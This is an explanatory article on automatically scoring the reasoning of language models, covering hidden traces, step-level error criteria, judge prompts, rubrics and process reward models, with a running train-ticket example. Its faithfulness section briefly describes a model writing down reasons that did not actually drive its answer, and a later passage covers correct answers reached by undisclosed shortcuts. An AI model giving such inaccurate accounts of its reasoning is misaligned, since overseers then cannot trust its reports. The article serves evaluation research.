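# Automated scoring of reasoning in language model responses to instructions

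## What is being scored when a model's reasoning is scored?

Automated scoring of reasoning means using software, usually a second language model, to grade the reasons a language model gives for its answers. Developers use the grades to compare models, pick the best of several attempts at a problem, and train new models. Human experts can do the same work, but they are slow and expensive, and models produce far more text than experts could read.

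An *instruction* is the user's request and any material that comes with it. The *response* is everything the model returns, including any explanation. The *reasoning trace*, which many researchers call the chain of thought, is the intermediate text the model writes while working toward an answer, whether or not the user sees it. A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to score another model's output.

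Suppose a user asks for a train ticket under €60 that arrives before noon, and wants the choice justified in at most three numbered steps. Three tickets are on sale:

| Ticket | Price | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| A | €48 | 12:20 |
| B | €55 | 11:40 |
| C | €62 | 10:50 |

The model returns this response:

1. Ticket C costs €62, which is over the limit, so it is out.
2. Ticket A is out because it costs €68.
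3. Ticket B costs €55 and arrives at 11:40, so choose B.

Ticket B is the right choice, since no other ticket meets both conditions, and the response keeps to three numbered steps. But step 2 is wrong. Ticket A costs €48 and should be rejected because it arrives twenty minutes after noon, which the response never mentions. A program that checks only the choice or the number of steps would give the response full marks. The score the reasoning should get depends on which text the judge reads and which kind of fault it looks for.

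### Which text an outside evaluator can read

The three numbered steps are an explanation that the model wrote for the user. Many current models write a lot of other text first. Here the model might have gone through the tickets in a different order, noticed the 12:20 arrival, and only then written the three steps. With the big hosted models, nobody outside the company can read that earlier text.

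According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation from late 2026, no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. The newer models return no thinking text by default, although the developer still pays for the whole hidden trace. Several recent Claude models may refuse if asked to copy their internal reasoning into the response. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5, describes much the same arrangement, with the raw trace hidden and a summary provided only on request. The "thought summaries" in Google's *Gemini thinking* are also condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts.

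OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries of a model's reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its o1 models in September 2024, it also cited competitive advantage. The developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that the company did not want other models trained on its work. This restriction doesn't apply to models with downloadable weights. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company's open-weight model sends its chain of thought and final answer to separate channels, so anyone who runs the model can read both.

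An outside evaluator can therefore always read the explanation in the response, sometimes a summary, and the raw trace only for open models. Summaries are awkward to grade. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but they could easily omit a detail such as one misread price. The summarizer could also introduce an error, which the judge would then attribute to the wrong model.

Many researchers avoid the problem by asking for the working as part of the response. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to return their solutions to physics problems as numbered steps with the final answer in a box. They call these solutions "traces", and much of the literature uses the word this way. They graded working that the models wrote for a reader, and the models may have produced a longer hidden trace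 before writing it.

### Four ways for a step to fail

The vocabulary for faults in reasoning is inconsistent. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys the existing terms and sorts them into four criteria, each of which applies to a single step.

*Groundedness* is whether a step is true to the information given in the instruction or its sources. If a document supplied with the question gives New York as Buddy Rich's birthplace, a step that gives Chicago is ungrounded.

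*Validity* is whether a step is free of error and follows from the earlier steps. For example, if the earlier steps establish that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step "Einstein died in 1965" is invalid, because 1879 + 76 = 1955. Some researchers require that the earlier steps entail the new one, while others require only that the new step does not contradict them. In mathematics, the test is usually just whether the calculation is correct.

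A step is *coherent* if everything it relies on has already been stated. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step explains where the 42 came from. The step may still be valid, since a reader might be able to work out the 42 from the question. How much a writer may leave out is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier describe two groups of annotators who disagreed about whether "A part of something is present in that something" was a necessary step in a scientific explanation.

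A step has *utility* if it helps to reach the correct answer. In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each of them once. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful, because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The step 7 − 5 = 2 is also correct, but it has no utility because there is no way to make 24 from 2, 4 and 6. Some researchers instead define utility as the probability of reaching the correct answer from that step onward. They can estimate this automatically with only an answer key, which makes it attractive at scale.

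A single step can fail on several criteria or on just one. Step 2 of the ticket response is ungrounded, because it uses a price of €68 where the list gives €48. Its inference is valid, since a €68 ticket would be over the limit, although a judge who takes validity to mean the absence of any error would mark it down on validity too. The step relies on nothing unstated. It also has utility, because rejecting A is part of the way to B, so a scorer that only estimates the chance of ending on the right ticket would have no reason to mark it down.

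All of this suits a tidy solution better than a raw trace, which may contain hesitation, wrong turns and corrections. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing metrics would give a correct self-correction a low score because it contradicts the steps before it. Yeadon and colleagues needed a special rule even for numbered solutions. Under their rule, trying an approach and then dropping it does not count as an error, but making a false claim along the way does.

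### Faithfulness is a separate question

The four criteria compare a step with the instruction, the other steps or the correct answer. *Faithfulness* is instead whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. In the ticket example, the model may have misread €48 as €68 and rejected A for that reason. Or it may have rejected A because of the arrival time and then written down a reason that did not affect its choice. Step 2 is worded the same and ungrounded in both cases, but it is faithful only in the first. Telling the two cases apart takes an experiment on the model, such as changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes, rather than a closer reading of the response.

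A trace may also show accurately what the model relied on and still be bad reasoning. For this reason, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) treat faithfulness and validity as separate targets in *Measuring AI Reasoning*.

Researchers use "faithfulness" in conflicting ways. Lee and Hockenmaier found that its most common meaning is logical consistency with the question and the previous steps, which amounts to groundedness and validity together. A high faithfulness score can therefore mean either that the steps agree with the source documents or that they contributed to the answer. "Hallucination" is also used inconsistently, by some researchers for any nonsensical or unsupported text and by others only for claims that the sources do not support.

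### Right answers with faulty reasoning

*Outcome evaluation* scores only the final answer, and *process evaluation* scores the steps that lead to it. Outcome evaluation is much easier. It would also be enough to judge the reasoning if correct answers almost always came with sound reasoning, which is nearly the case on easy problems.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, tested this in mathematics. They took solutions from twelve open models of the Qwen and LLaMA families and asked experts with doctoral-level training to find the earliest faulty step in each, if there was one. Among the solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found the following:

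| Problem set | Level | Correct-answer solutions | With a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH | competition | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

Lee and Hockenmaier repeat the last figure in their survey, but it is easy to misread. Its denominator is 500 correct-answer solutions that Zheng and colleagues selected, not all the correct answers the models produced. Zheng and colleagues balanced the selection so that neither the weakest nor the strongest models dominated it. They also discarded about 30% of all the solutions they sent for annotation, mostly because no three of up to five experts agreed on a verdict. They counted a missing justification as an error, so some of the 259 solutions may have gaps rather than false statements. The trend is more reliable than any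 one percentage, because the researchers used the same procedure on all four sets and the error rate rose with difficulty for every model they tested.

Those models are now two years old. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across many subjects. The final answer was correct in 154 solutions, and 24 of those, or about 16%, contained a reasoning error. The drop from 52% to 16% is not evidence of progress, because the subject is different and Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted proof as an error. The 16% is also uncertain, because the lead author had to decide between conflicting verdicts for 16 of the 24 solutions. Still, it is good evidence that stronger models continue to make reasoning errors in solutions with correct answers.

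A model can also reach the right answer by replacing the crucial step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula from memory or extrapolating from a few cases, and a check of individual steps can miss this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts in eleven models' solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, looked at the answers that had been marked correct. GPT-4.1 had the highest share that came from shortcuts, 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, 8.2%.

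These percentages are uncertain, because the panel agreed with human experts on about 75% of a labelled sample. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, since the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had confirmed. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean, and for a model that rarely takes shortcuts, false alarms at that rate would outnumber the misses. The lowest figure, Gemini's, also came from a stricter test. No model judged its own work, so both of the other judges had to object to a Gemini solution, while two objections out of three were enough for models outside the panel.

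What should count as a shortcut is also debatable. In one case from Ren and colleagues, the task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until one set matched. Ren and colleagues class this as an invalid shortcut because the problem was supposed to call for number theory. But a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. The argument is sound, and the only objection is that the model did not show the skill the question was meant to test. A scorer of the process has to decide whether to penalize that.

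### Does the process matter if the result is right?

Nwadike and colleagues argue for scoring the process, starting from a definition of reasoning as search. A system begins with an input *x*, moves through a series of states, *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁) and so on, and stops at the first state that passes a test for having reached the goal. This is a search because what the system has found so far determines both which step it takes next and when it stops.

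A system can often produce the same answer without any search. One example is a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has seen the definition of "appeal to ignorance" can recall the name. In another example, someone wants to go "to where the people were", and the association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option. Even a hard mathematics question can become a test of memory if it, or thousands like it, appeared in the training data. A correct answer adds the same amount to accuracy whether or not the model searched for it, so accuracy is a poor guide to how the model will do on a new kind of problem.

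They also argue that accuracy is little help in finding out what went wrong. This seems right, since a developer who knows only that a model books the wrong ticket 5% of the time has nowhere to start. Seeing "it costs €68" in the model's reasoning and checking it against the price list would give them a good idea of where to look.

Nwadike and colleagues' argument is weaker on access. They prefer written reasoning to measurements of a model's internal states partly because companies do not share the internals of their best models. But companies mostly keep the raw reasoning traces private too. For models whose traces are private, the argument supports scoring an explanation or a summary, which is less than Nwadike and colleagues are asking for.

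The opposing view is that only results matter. Someone who needs to be in another city by noon wants the right ticket, which is ticket B. Lee and Hockenmaier favour evaluating traces, but they accept that the need for it in building stronger reasoning models is "under debate". They cite DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model whose developers relied heavily on rewards for correct final answers.

Results are also much easier to agree on. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators independently marked 18 solutions. Any two of them agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error, so even experts have trouble identifying what a process score is meant to detect.

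Ren and colleagues told three strong models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up on a problem instead. Under the strictest version of the instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the lost accuracy had never reflected reasoning ability. But a user who only wanted correct answers would get about eight fewer per hundred problems.

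Much of this disagreement is about what the score is for. If someone can check every answer before using it, the results view is hard to fault. The view is weaker when there is no answer key, or when the score is supposed to predict what the model will do next. In the ticket example, the misread price in step 2 did no harm because ticket A also arrived too late. If A had arrived at 11:20 and B had been sold out, the same mistake would have left the user with no ticket. A simpler objection to scoring only the choice is that the user asked for a justification, so the reasons are part of the result, and one of them is false.

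## How does a judge model turn a response into a score?

A judge call is one request to a language model. A program fills a template with the text that needs a score, sends it to the judge, and extracts the score from the output.

### What goes into a judge call

Every judge prompt contains the instruction and the response. In the ticket example, the instruction is the user's request with its table of tickets, and the response is the model's three numbered steps. An evaluator can add a *reference answer*, here "ticket B", and a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria with or without point values. The prompt usually ends with the output format. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) left out the reference answer and had its judges return a number from 1 to 5 after the label "Score:".

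Many evaluators also ask for a rationale, a short explanation of the score. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) had the judge write the rationale before the score. A language model writes from start to end, so a rationale can only affect a score that comes after it. *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) put the scores first, followed by a one-sentence reason for each. Those reasons help a person check the scores but cannot have influenced them.

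Ye and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to agreement between GPT-4's scores and those of human labelers. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the responses in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.68 with the full prompt, 0.65 without the rubric, 0.63 without the rationale, and 0.52 without the reference answer. Removing the reference answer lowered agreement the most, presumably because GPT-4 in 2023 often could not work out the right answer itself.

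Finally, a program extracts the score from the judge's output, either by finding the number after a label or by reading named fields from a structured format such as JSON. An extra remark or a missing field can leave the program with no score, so prompts tend to specify the format strictly. Repeating the same call can also produce different scores. Murugadoss and colleagues ran each prompt 20 times and averaged the results.

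### The probability-weighted score

A judge that returns whole numbers from 1 to 5 gives many responses the same score. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) saw this in *G-EVAL*, an early method for judging summaries and dialogue. They gave the judge a task description and a criterion, had it write its own evaluation steps, and asked it to fill in a form with a score. On some tasks, one score, such as 3, dominated the results. The judge usually returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals.

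Their solution uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next piece of text. If the possible scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and the judge gives them probabilities *p*(*s*₁) to *p*(*s*ₙ), the final score is

score = *p*(*s*₁) × *s*₁ + … + *p*(*s*ₙ) × *s*ₙ

Suppose a judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the scores 3, 4 and 5. The weighted score is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1, while the most likely score is 4. For a weaker response with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the most likely score is still 4, but the weighted score is 3.7.

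GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled its output 20 times and used the frequencies instead. On news summaries, the average correlation with human ratings rose only slightly, from 0.502 to 0.514 with GPT-4 and from 0.346 to 0.401 with the weaker GPT-3.5.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports a broader test, in which GPT-4o and three small open models predicted which of two responses people preferred. The weighted mean was more accurate than the most likely judgment in 92 of 120 comparisons. Having the judge write a brief explanation before the score narrowed the spread of probabilities. For GPT-4o scoring single responses on one dataset, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once a judge has written that the price in step 2 is wrong, it may put nearly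 all the probability on one score, and then weighting changes little.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still uses this method, with GPT-4o and a scale from 0 to 100. A 60% probability of 30 and a 40% probability of 40 give a score of 34. The method requires access to the judge's probabilities or enough repeated calls to estimate them. If the judge assigns some probability to text that is not a score, the evaluator also has to rescale the probabilities of the scores. In the earlier example that gave 4.1, if a tenth of the probability went to other words, the sum without rescaling would be 3.69.

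### One response, two or several

A judge can score a single response, choose between two, or rank a whole list. Scoring ten responses one at a time takes ten calls, while ranking them together can take one. Comparing every pair takes 90 calls, because there are 45 pairs and evaluators usually run each pair in both orders in case the judge favors a position.

Single scoring misses small differences between responses because the judge has nothing to compare the response with. Paired comparison can detect these differences, but it doesn't show how good either response is on its own. If a rival to the ticket response also rejected ticket A because of an invented price, the judge would still pick a winner or declare a tie, and the verdict would not show that both responses contain a false reason. This is a serious drawback for finding faults in reasoning, and ranking shares it. Ranking also requires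 the judge to consider all the responses at once, and their positions in a longer list give it more ways to be biased by order.

Whether a judge should compare two responses or score each one separately depends partly on the judge. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known preference, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o picked the preferred response 90.5% of the time when it compared the two and 88.0% when it scored them separately. The smaller judges often did better with separate scores.

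The formats can also contradict each other. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's five-point scores conflicted with its own paired verdicts on 23% of pairs. These conflicts include cases where two responses had equal scores but one won the comparison, so part of the 23% comes from the coarse scale. A finer scale combined with probability weighting reduced the figure to 15%.

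A judge's paired verdicts may also be inconsistent with each other. A judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or it can call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. The second pattern is much more common, and it isn't necessarily a mistake. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, the difference between A and C may be the only one large enough to notice.

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that such inconsistencies matter less than they seem to. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text *i* a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). Two texts of equal strength each win half the time, so a reversed verdict between them is weak evidence of a bad judge. If their strengths differ by 3, the stronger text should win about 95% of the time, so a reversal is much better evidence of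 a bad judge.

One study tested six small judges on school texts that teachers had compared for readability, and on student essays. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict when the two texts swapped positions for 66% of the closest pairs and 96% of the most distant ones. Gemma-3-4B did so for only 22% of all pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet the two judges' rankings matched the teachers' about equally well. This is reassuring for rough rankings, but less helpful for choosing between two leading models, where most pairs are likely to be close. Neither set of texts tests whether a judge can check reasoning steps.

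A compromise is to compare a response with fixed examples. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) describes a method for scoring summaries in which a model first writes an example for each score from 1 to 5. The judge then gives probabilities that the new summary is better than, worse than or similar to each example, and a weighted sum turns these into one score. This restores an absolute scale, but the quality of the scale depends on the examples.

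### From one grade to a rubric for each question

A reader could not tell from an overall grade of 4 that the problem with the ticket response is a price. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a shift away from such grades since 2023. They call a rubric *holistic* if it produces one overall judgment, *analytic* if it produces a score for each of several qualities, and *atomic* if it reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Checklists of an instruction's constraints are usually atomic.

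FLASK, an early analytic system by Ye and colleagues, defined twelve skills, had GPT-4 select the three most relevant to each instruction, and scored the response on each from 1 to 5. With GPT-4 as the judge, these scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.64 for a single overall grade. Three of the twelve skills concern logic: whether the final answer is correct, whether the steps avoid contradiction, and whether any step is unnecessary. The ticket response could get full marks on all three despite its false price, so scoring general skills can miss a specific fault.

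Ye and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write up to five questions about each of their 89 hardest instructions, and removed the poor questions by hand. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to read each question and answer and write a rubric with about eight criteria, each with its own descriptions of the scores from 0 to 5. A rubric for the ticket response might include "gives each ticket's price and arrival time as listed" and "gives a true reason for rejecting each of the other tickets", both of which step 2 fails.

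Two human raters compared the tailored rubrics with a fixed list of nine criteria on 240 question–answer pairs, without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, the tailored rubrics scored 3.97 for relevance and 4.24 for coverage, while the fixed list scored 3.33 and 4.03. This is decent evidence that the tailored rubrics fit the questions better, but the evidence that they lead to better scores is weaker. CriticGen's scores correlate at 0.96 with a set of reference scores, but GPT-5 produced the references, and Du and colleagues kept only those on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview agreed with it. The result shows that a small model can learn to imitate GPT-5 on cases where strong judges agree, but not whether people would give the same scores.

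Writing the rubric after seeing the answer also means that two answers to the same question can get different rubrics, so a 4 on one may not mean the same as a 4 on the other. This matters less for CriticGen's main purpose, suggesting improvements to a particular answer, than it would for a leaderboard.

### Does a more detailed prompt help?

Murugadoss and colleagues tested this in 2024 with eight datasets of human ratings. One prompt asked only for the quality of the response, another named a criterion such as "logicality", and the most detailed one defined the criterion and described each score. These are the correlations with human ratings, using the Pearson measure, which compares the scores themselves rather than their order:

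| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, all datasets | All judges, step-by-step solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality in general | 0.414 | 0.294 |
| Criterion named | 0.468 | 0.349 |
| Criterion and scores defined | 0.469 | 0.392 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4 Turbo, but defining it added almost nothing. Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that judges benefit little from highly detailed instructions. However, definitions did help on the dataset of step-by-step solutions, which is the closest to scoring reasoning. Some of that gain may come from weaker judges, since the figure combines results from all the judges.

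They also tried using no prompt and scoring the response by how predictable it was to the model. For criteria of textual quality such as fluency, this gave a higher correlation than prompting did, 0.51 against 0.44. For step-by-step solutions the correlation was only 0.16, perhaps because a false step can be as fluent as a true one.

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison with current judges. The 2024 result also concerns general definitions that would apply to any response, so we can't tell from it whether a judge benefits from details about the specific question, such as the fact that ticket A costs €48.

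### A full example: the Filtered Reasoning Score

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete rubric for reasoning. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives the problem, the full response, the correct answer and four criteria. It returns four whole numbers from 1 to 5 and no rationale. The last column below shows how a judge might apply the rubric to the ticket response.

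| Criterion | Requirement for a 5 | Ticket response |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Consistent, on topic, no contradictions | 5 |
| Utility | Every step necessary and correct | 4 |
| Coherence | Each step follows naturally from the last | 5 |
| Factuality | Every statement accurate and grounded in the problem | 3 |

"Faithfulness" here means internal consistency, which is close to validity, and does not concern how the model reached its answer. "Factuality" includes groundedness. To get one number, Pathak and colleagues subtract 1 from each score, divide by 4 and average the results. The ticket response gets (1 + 0.75 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.81, which is high for a response in which one of the three reasons is false.

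Across models and benchmarks, the scores for faithfulness, utility and coherence also correlated with one another at 0.90 or more. Of the four criteria, only factuality varied much on its own. GPT-4o-mini seems to base the other three scores on a single overall judgment of the logic.

"Filtered" in the name means that only some traces get a score. A system that makes several attempts at a problem often keeps the one in which the model is most confident. Pathak and colleagues argue that averaging over all attempts therefore gives too much weight to ones that nobody would see, and that a correct answer with low confidence is more likely to be luck. They sampled 16 traces per problem and measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of the least likely tenth of the tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time). They pooled each model's traces on each benchmark and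 scored a sample from the most confident 10%.

They tested nine open models on six benchmarks. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both solved 63.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but their filtered scores were 94.0 and 77.5 out of 100, respectively. Over all six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B ranked first in accuracy and seventh in filtered score, while the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ranked eighth in accuracy and second in filtered score.

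Part of that last reversal has little to do with the rubric, because counting correct answers among the most confident traces would also have put the small DeepSeek model ahead. Its accuracy was 42.9% on ordinary single attempts but 70.2% on its most confident traces, while Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 64.5%.

The rubric adds information beyond accuracy for Phi-4-Reasoning, which had the highest accuracy on confident traces, 79.3%, but a filtered score of only 69.7. Many of its confident traces contained a short correct solution followed by pages of repetition. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it raises the measured confidence. The low score reflects a real defect in the output, though arguably not in the solution itself.

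As a check, ten people scored 500 of the traces, one person per trace. GPT-4o-mini's scores were within one point of theirs 78% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a five-point scale. Both the people and the judge could see the correct answer, so either could have scored the reasoning lower because the result was wrong or higher because it was right.

### Hiding the final answer from the judge

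*Outcome isolation* is meant to prevent this. The evaluator removes the final answer from the response and withholds the reference answer, so the judge cannot grade the reasoning by its result. Li and colleagues did this for 1,500 questions about text-heavy images, such as receipts, forms and charts. They deleted the separate line with the final answer and gave GPT-5.4 the image, the question, the remaining steps and a set of reference steps. They explained in the prompt that good reasoning can come with a wrong answer and that the reference steps are not an answer key.

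The judge answers yes or no on four criteria: whether the reasoning is the kind the question requires, whether its key claims can be traced to the image or question, whether it covers the necessary steps, and whether it avoids invented information. The score is the share of yes answers. A strict judge might give the ticket response only 0.25, because the €68 is untraceable and invented and the late arrival of ticket A is missing. A single mistake thus loses the response three of its four points. The same response got 0.81 under the rubric of Pathak and colleagues, so neither score means much without its rubric.

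In the ticket response, deleting a separate answer line would not hide the answer from the judge, because step 3 ends with "so choose B" and would reveal the choice even without those words. A capable judge could also solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the reasoning. Isolating the reasoning makes it harder to grade by the result but cannot prevent it.

The judge seems to score reasoning separately from the final answer to some extent. On the 118 hardest questions, the 18 models Li and colleagues tested averaged 9% for their final answers but 68% for their reasoning. On the questions that every model answered correctly, the reasoning averaged 97%. The 68% may mean that the models reasoned well up to one bad detail, such as a misread field, or that the judge missed errors that the correct answer would have exposed. In a check on 300 responses, the judge's scores correlated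 at 0.93 with the majority view of three doctoral students, which makes widespread leniency less likely, although the sample was not limited to the hardest questions.

Isolation removes the reference answer, the input that helped GPT-4 most in the FLASK experiment. Li and colleagues compensate by giving the judge reference steps, which show what sound reasoning could look like without stating the result as such. Someone has to write and check these steps for every question, and a judge that follows them too closely may penalize a correct solution that uses a different method. The prompt instructs the judge to accept equivalent reasoning.

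## How can a faulty step in the reasoning be found automatically?

If the whole ticket response gets a single low grade, the developer still has to work out that the problem is a price in step 2. To find the faulty step automatically, a program has to split the reasoning into steps and score each one.

### Cutting the reasoning into steps

The ticket response came with numbered steps, but a raw reasoning trace is mostly unnumbered text. According to Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, most researchers simply cut it at every blank line. The trouble is that models often put blank lines around an equation:

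> The remaining distance is 240 − 150 = 90 km, so at 60 km/h the rest of the trip takes 1.5 hours.

Cutting here gives three steps, one of which, "The remaining distance is", makes no claim. The same rule can also split a block of code or a list of cases. Wang and colleagues cut at a blank line only if the text before it ends with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, which keeps this example whole. But if a model uses only single line breaks, their rule can count a page of reasoning as one step. They chose not to have a language model place the cuts, because the cuts vary from run to run and the model may alter the text while copying it.

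The size of the steps also affects the scores. When Wang and colleagues used their rule to split 1,920 traces from Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, the average trace had 154 steps of about 85 tokens each. Splitting the same traces into half as many steps would change the share of faulty steps. Lee and Hockenmaier note that a model's formatting depends heavily on its training examples, so a single rule can split two models' traces into steps of very different sizes.

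### Similarity and contradiction

Early metrics compared each step with the question, using small models that could not reason much themselves. The best known are in *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which dates from the time of GPT-3. Its basic measure is *alignment*. A program turns each step and each sentence of the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For a step *h* and a question with sentences *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

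alignment(*h*) = [1 + the largest of cos(*h*, *s*₁), …, cos(*h*, *s*ₙ)] / 2

A step that closely resembles some sentence in the question gets a score near 1. This helps to find steps that are off topic, but it is a poor test of truth. "Ticket A costs €68" and "Ticket A costs €48" differ by one digit, so they probably have similar vectors. If one were in the question and the other in the reasoning, the false step would score well.

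Golovneva and colleagues therefore added an *entailment model*, a classifier that estimates whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It should catch contradictions like the one between the two prices. But it compares a step with only one other sentence at a time. In the earlier example about Einstein, "Einstein died in 1965" contradicts "Einstein was born in 1879" and "Einstein died at 76" only when those two are taken together.

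Some of the other ROSCOE scores need a reference solution. To find a missing step, for instance, the program looks for the reference step with the weakest match anywhere in the response. This method would penalize a correct solution that used a different approach.

ReCEval, a set of metrics from 2023, also used entailment models to check whether steps were correct, although language models were already better at this by then. In results that Lee and Hockenmaier collected on commonsense questions, an entailment model did well on groundedness but scored more than 10 points below language-model judges on validity.

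### Information gain

ReCEval also measured whether a step provides new information that helps to reach the answer. The idea is to compare how well a model can predict the answer with and without the step:

gain = log₂ *g*(answer | question, step) − log₂ *g*′(answer | question)

Here *g* is a model trained to predict the answer from the question and the step, and *g*′ is trained to predict it from the question alone. If the step raises the probability of the answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log₂(0.8 / 0.2) = 2 bits. A negative gain means the step made the answer harder to predict.

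This is a measure of utility, and a false step can score high on it. Step 1 of the ticket response rules out ticket C, so suppose a model that has read this far gives ticket B a probability of 0.5. Step 2 then rules out ticket A for a false reason, and the probability of B rises to nearly 1. The gain is almost 1 bit, the same as if the step had given the true reason. On easy questions, even a good step scores low. If the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, no step can gain more than about 0.07 bits.

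### Process reward models

A *process reward model* is trained to give each step a numerical score. It is usually a language model with a small extra component on its last layer that outputs a number instead of text. Scoring a step this way takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text.

The meaning of the number depends on the training labels. Some developers pay people to mark each step as correct or incorrect, and train the model to predict those marks. Others generate the labels automatically, most simply by having a language model finish the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the label is 0.75. Such labels measure utility, so step 2 of the ticket response would get a high label despite its false price. Lee and Hockenmaier found that developers often train on one kind of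 label and test on the other without distinguishing them.

A related design, the *generative verifier*, writes a short rationale before the extra component produces the score. This takes more compute, but the score can then depend on reasoning about the step.

### Judges that name the faulty step

An ordinary language model can also find faulty steps when given a suitable prompt. The evaluator can ask it whether the whole trace is correct, which step is the first faulty one, or whether each step is correct, one at a time.

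In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked judges for the first faulty step in solutions to olympiad problems, and separately had them label every step so that a program could pick out the first one labelled wrong. On a scale where 100 is perfect, labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling each step makes a judge inspect it more closely. But this didn't help every judge, and the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

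A judge may also approve a step because it reads well, or because the judge wrote it. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) try to remove these biases in *FACT-E*, published in April 2026. They call the property they measure "faithfulness", but they mean that each part of the reasoning is correct and depends properly on what came before, which is closer to validity. The method has four stages:

1. Cut the trace after one of its steps.
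2. Have the model write a new continuation from that point with a deliberate error, such as a wrong operation or a missing step.
3. Ask the judge whether the original continuation or the corrupted one is better.
4. Repeat this for other cuts and other types of error, and take the share of comparisons that the original wins.

A language model writes both continuations from the same opening, so a preference for familiar wording should affect them about equally. Sun and colleagues then multiply the share of wins by the judge's average confidence that the trace leads to the correct answer.

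The comparison may well reduce bias, but it changes what the score means. The judge has to prefer the original to a version with a planted error, which it can do even when the original contains an error of its own. For example, if the corrupted continuation of the ticket response chose ticket C after ruling it out, the judge would prefer the original at that cut despite its false price. The score can also fall for reasons other than error. In one published example, a solution correctly explains that 1 raised to any power is 1, but it scored only 0.596, apparently because it also makes the irrelevant remark that any number raised to the power of 0 is 1.

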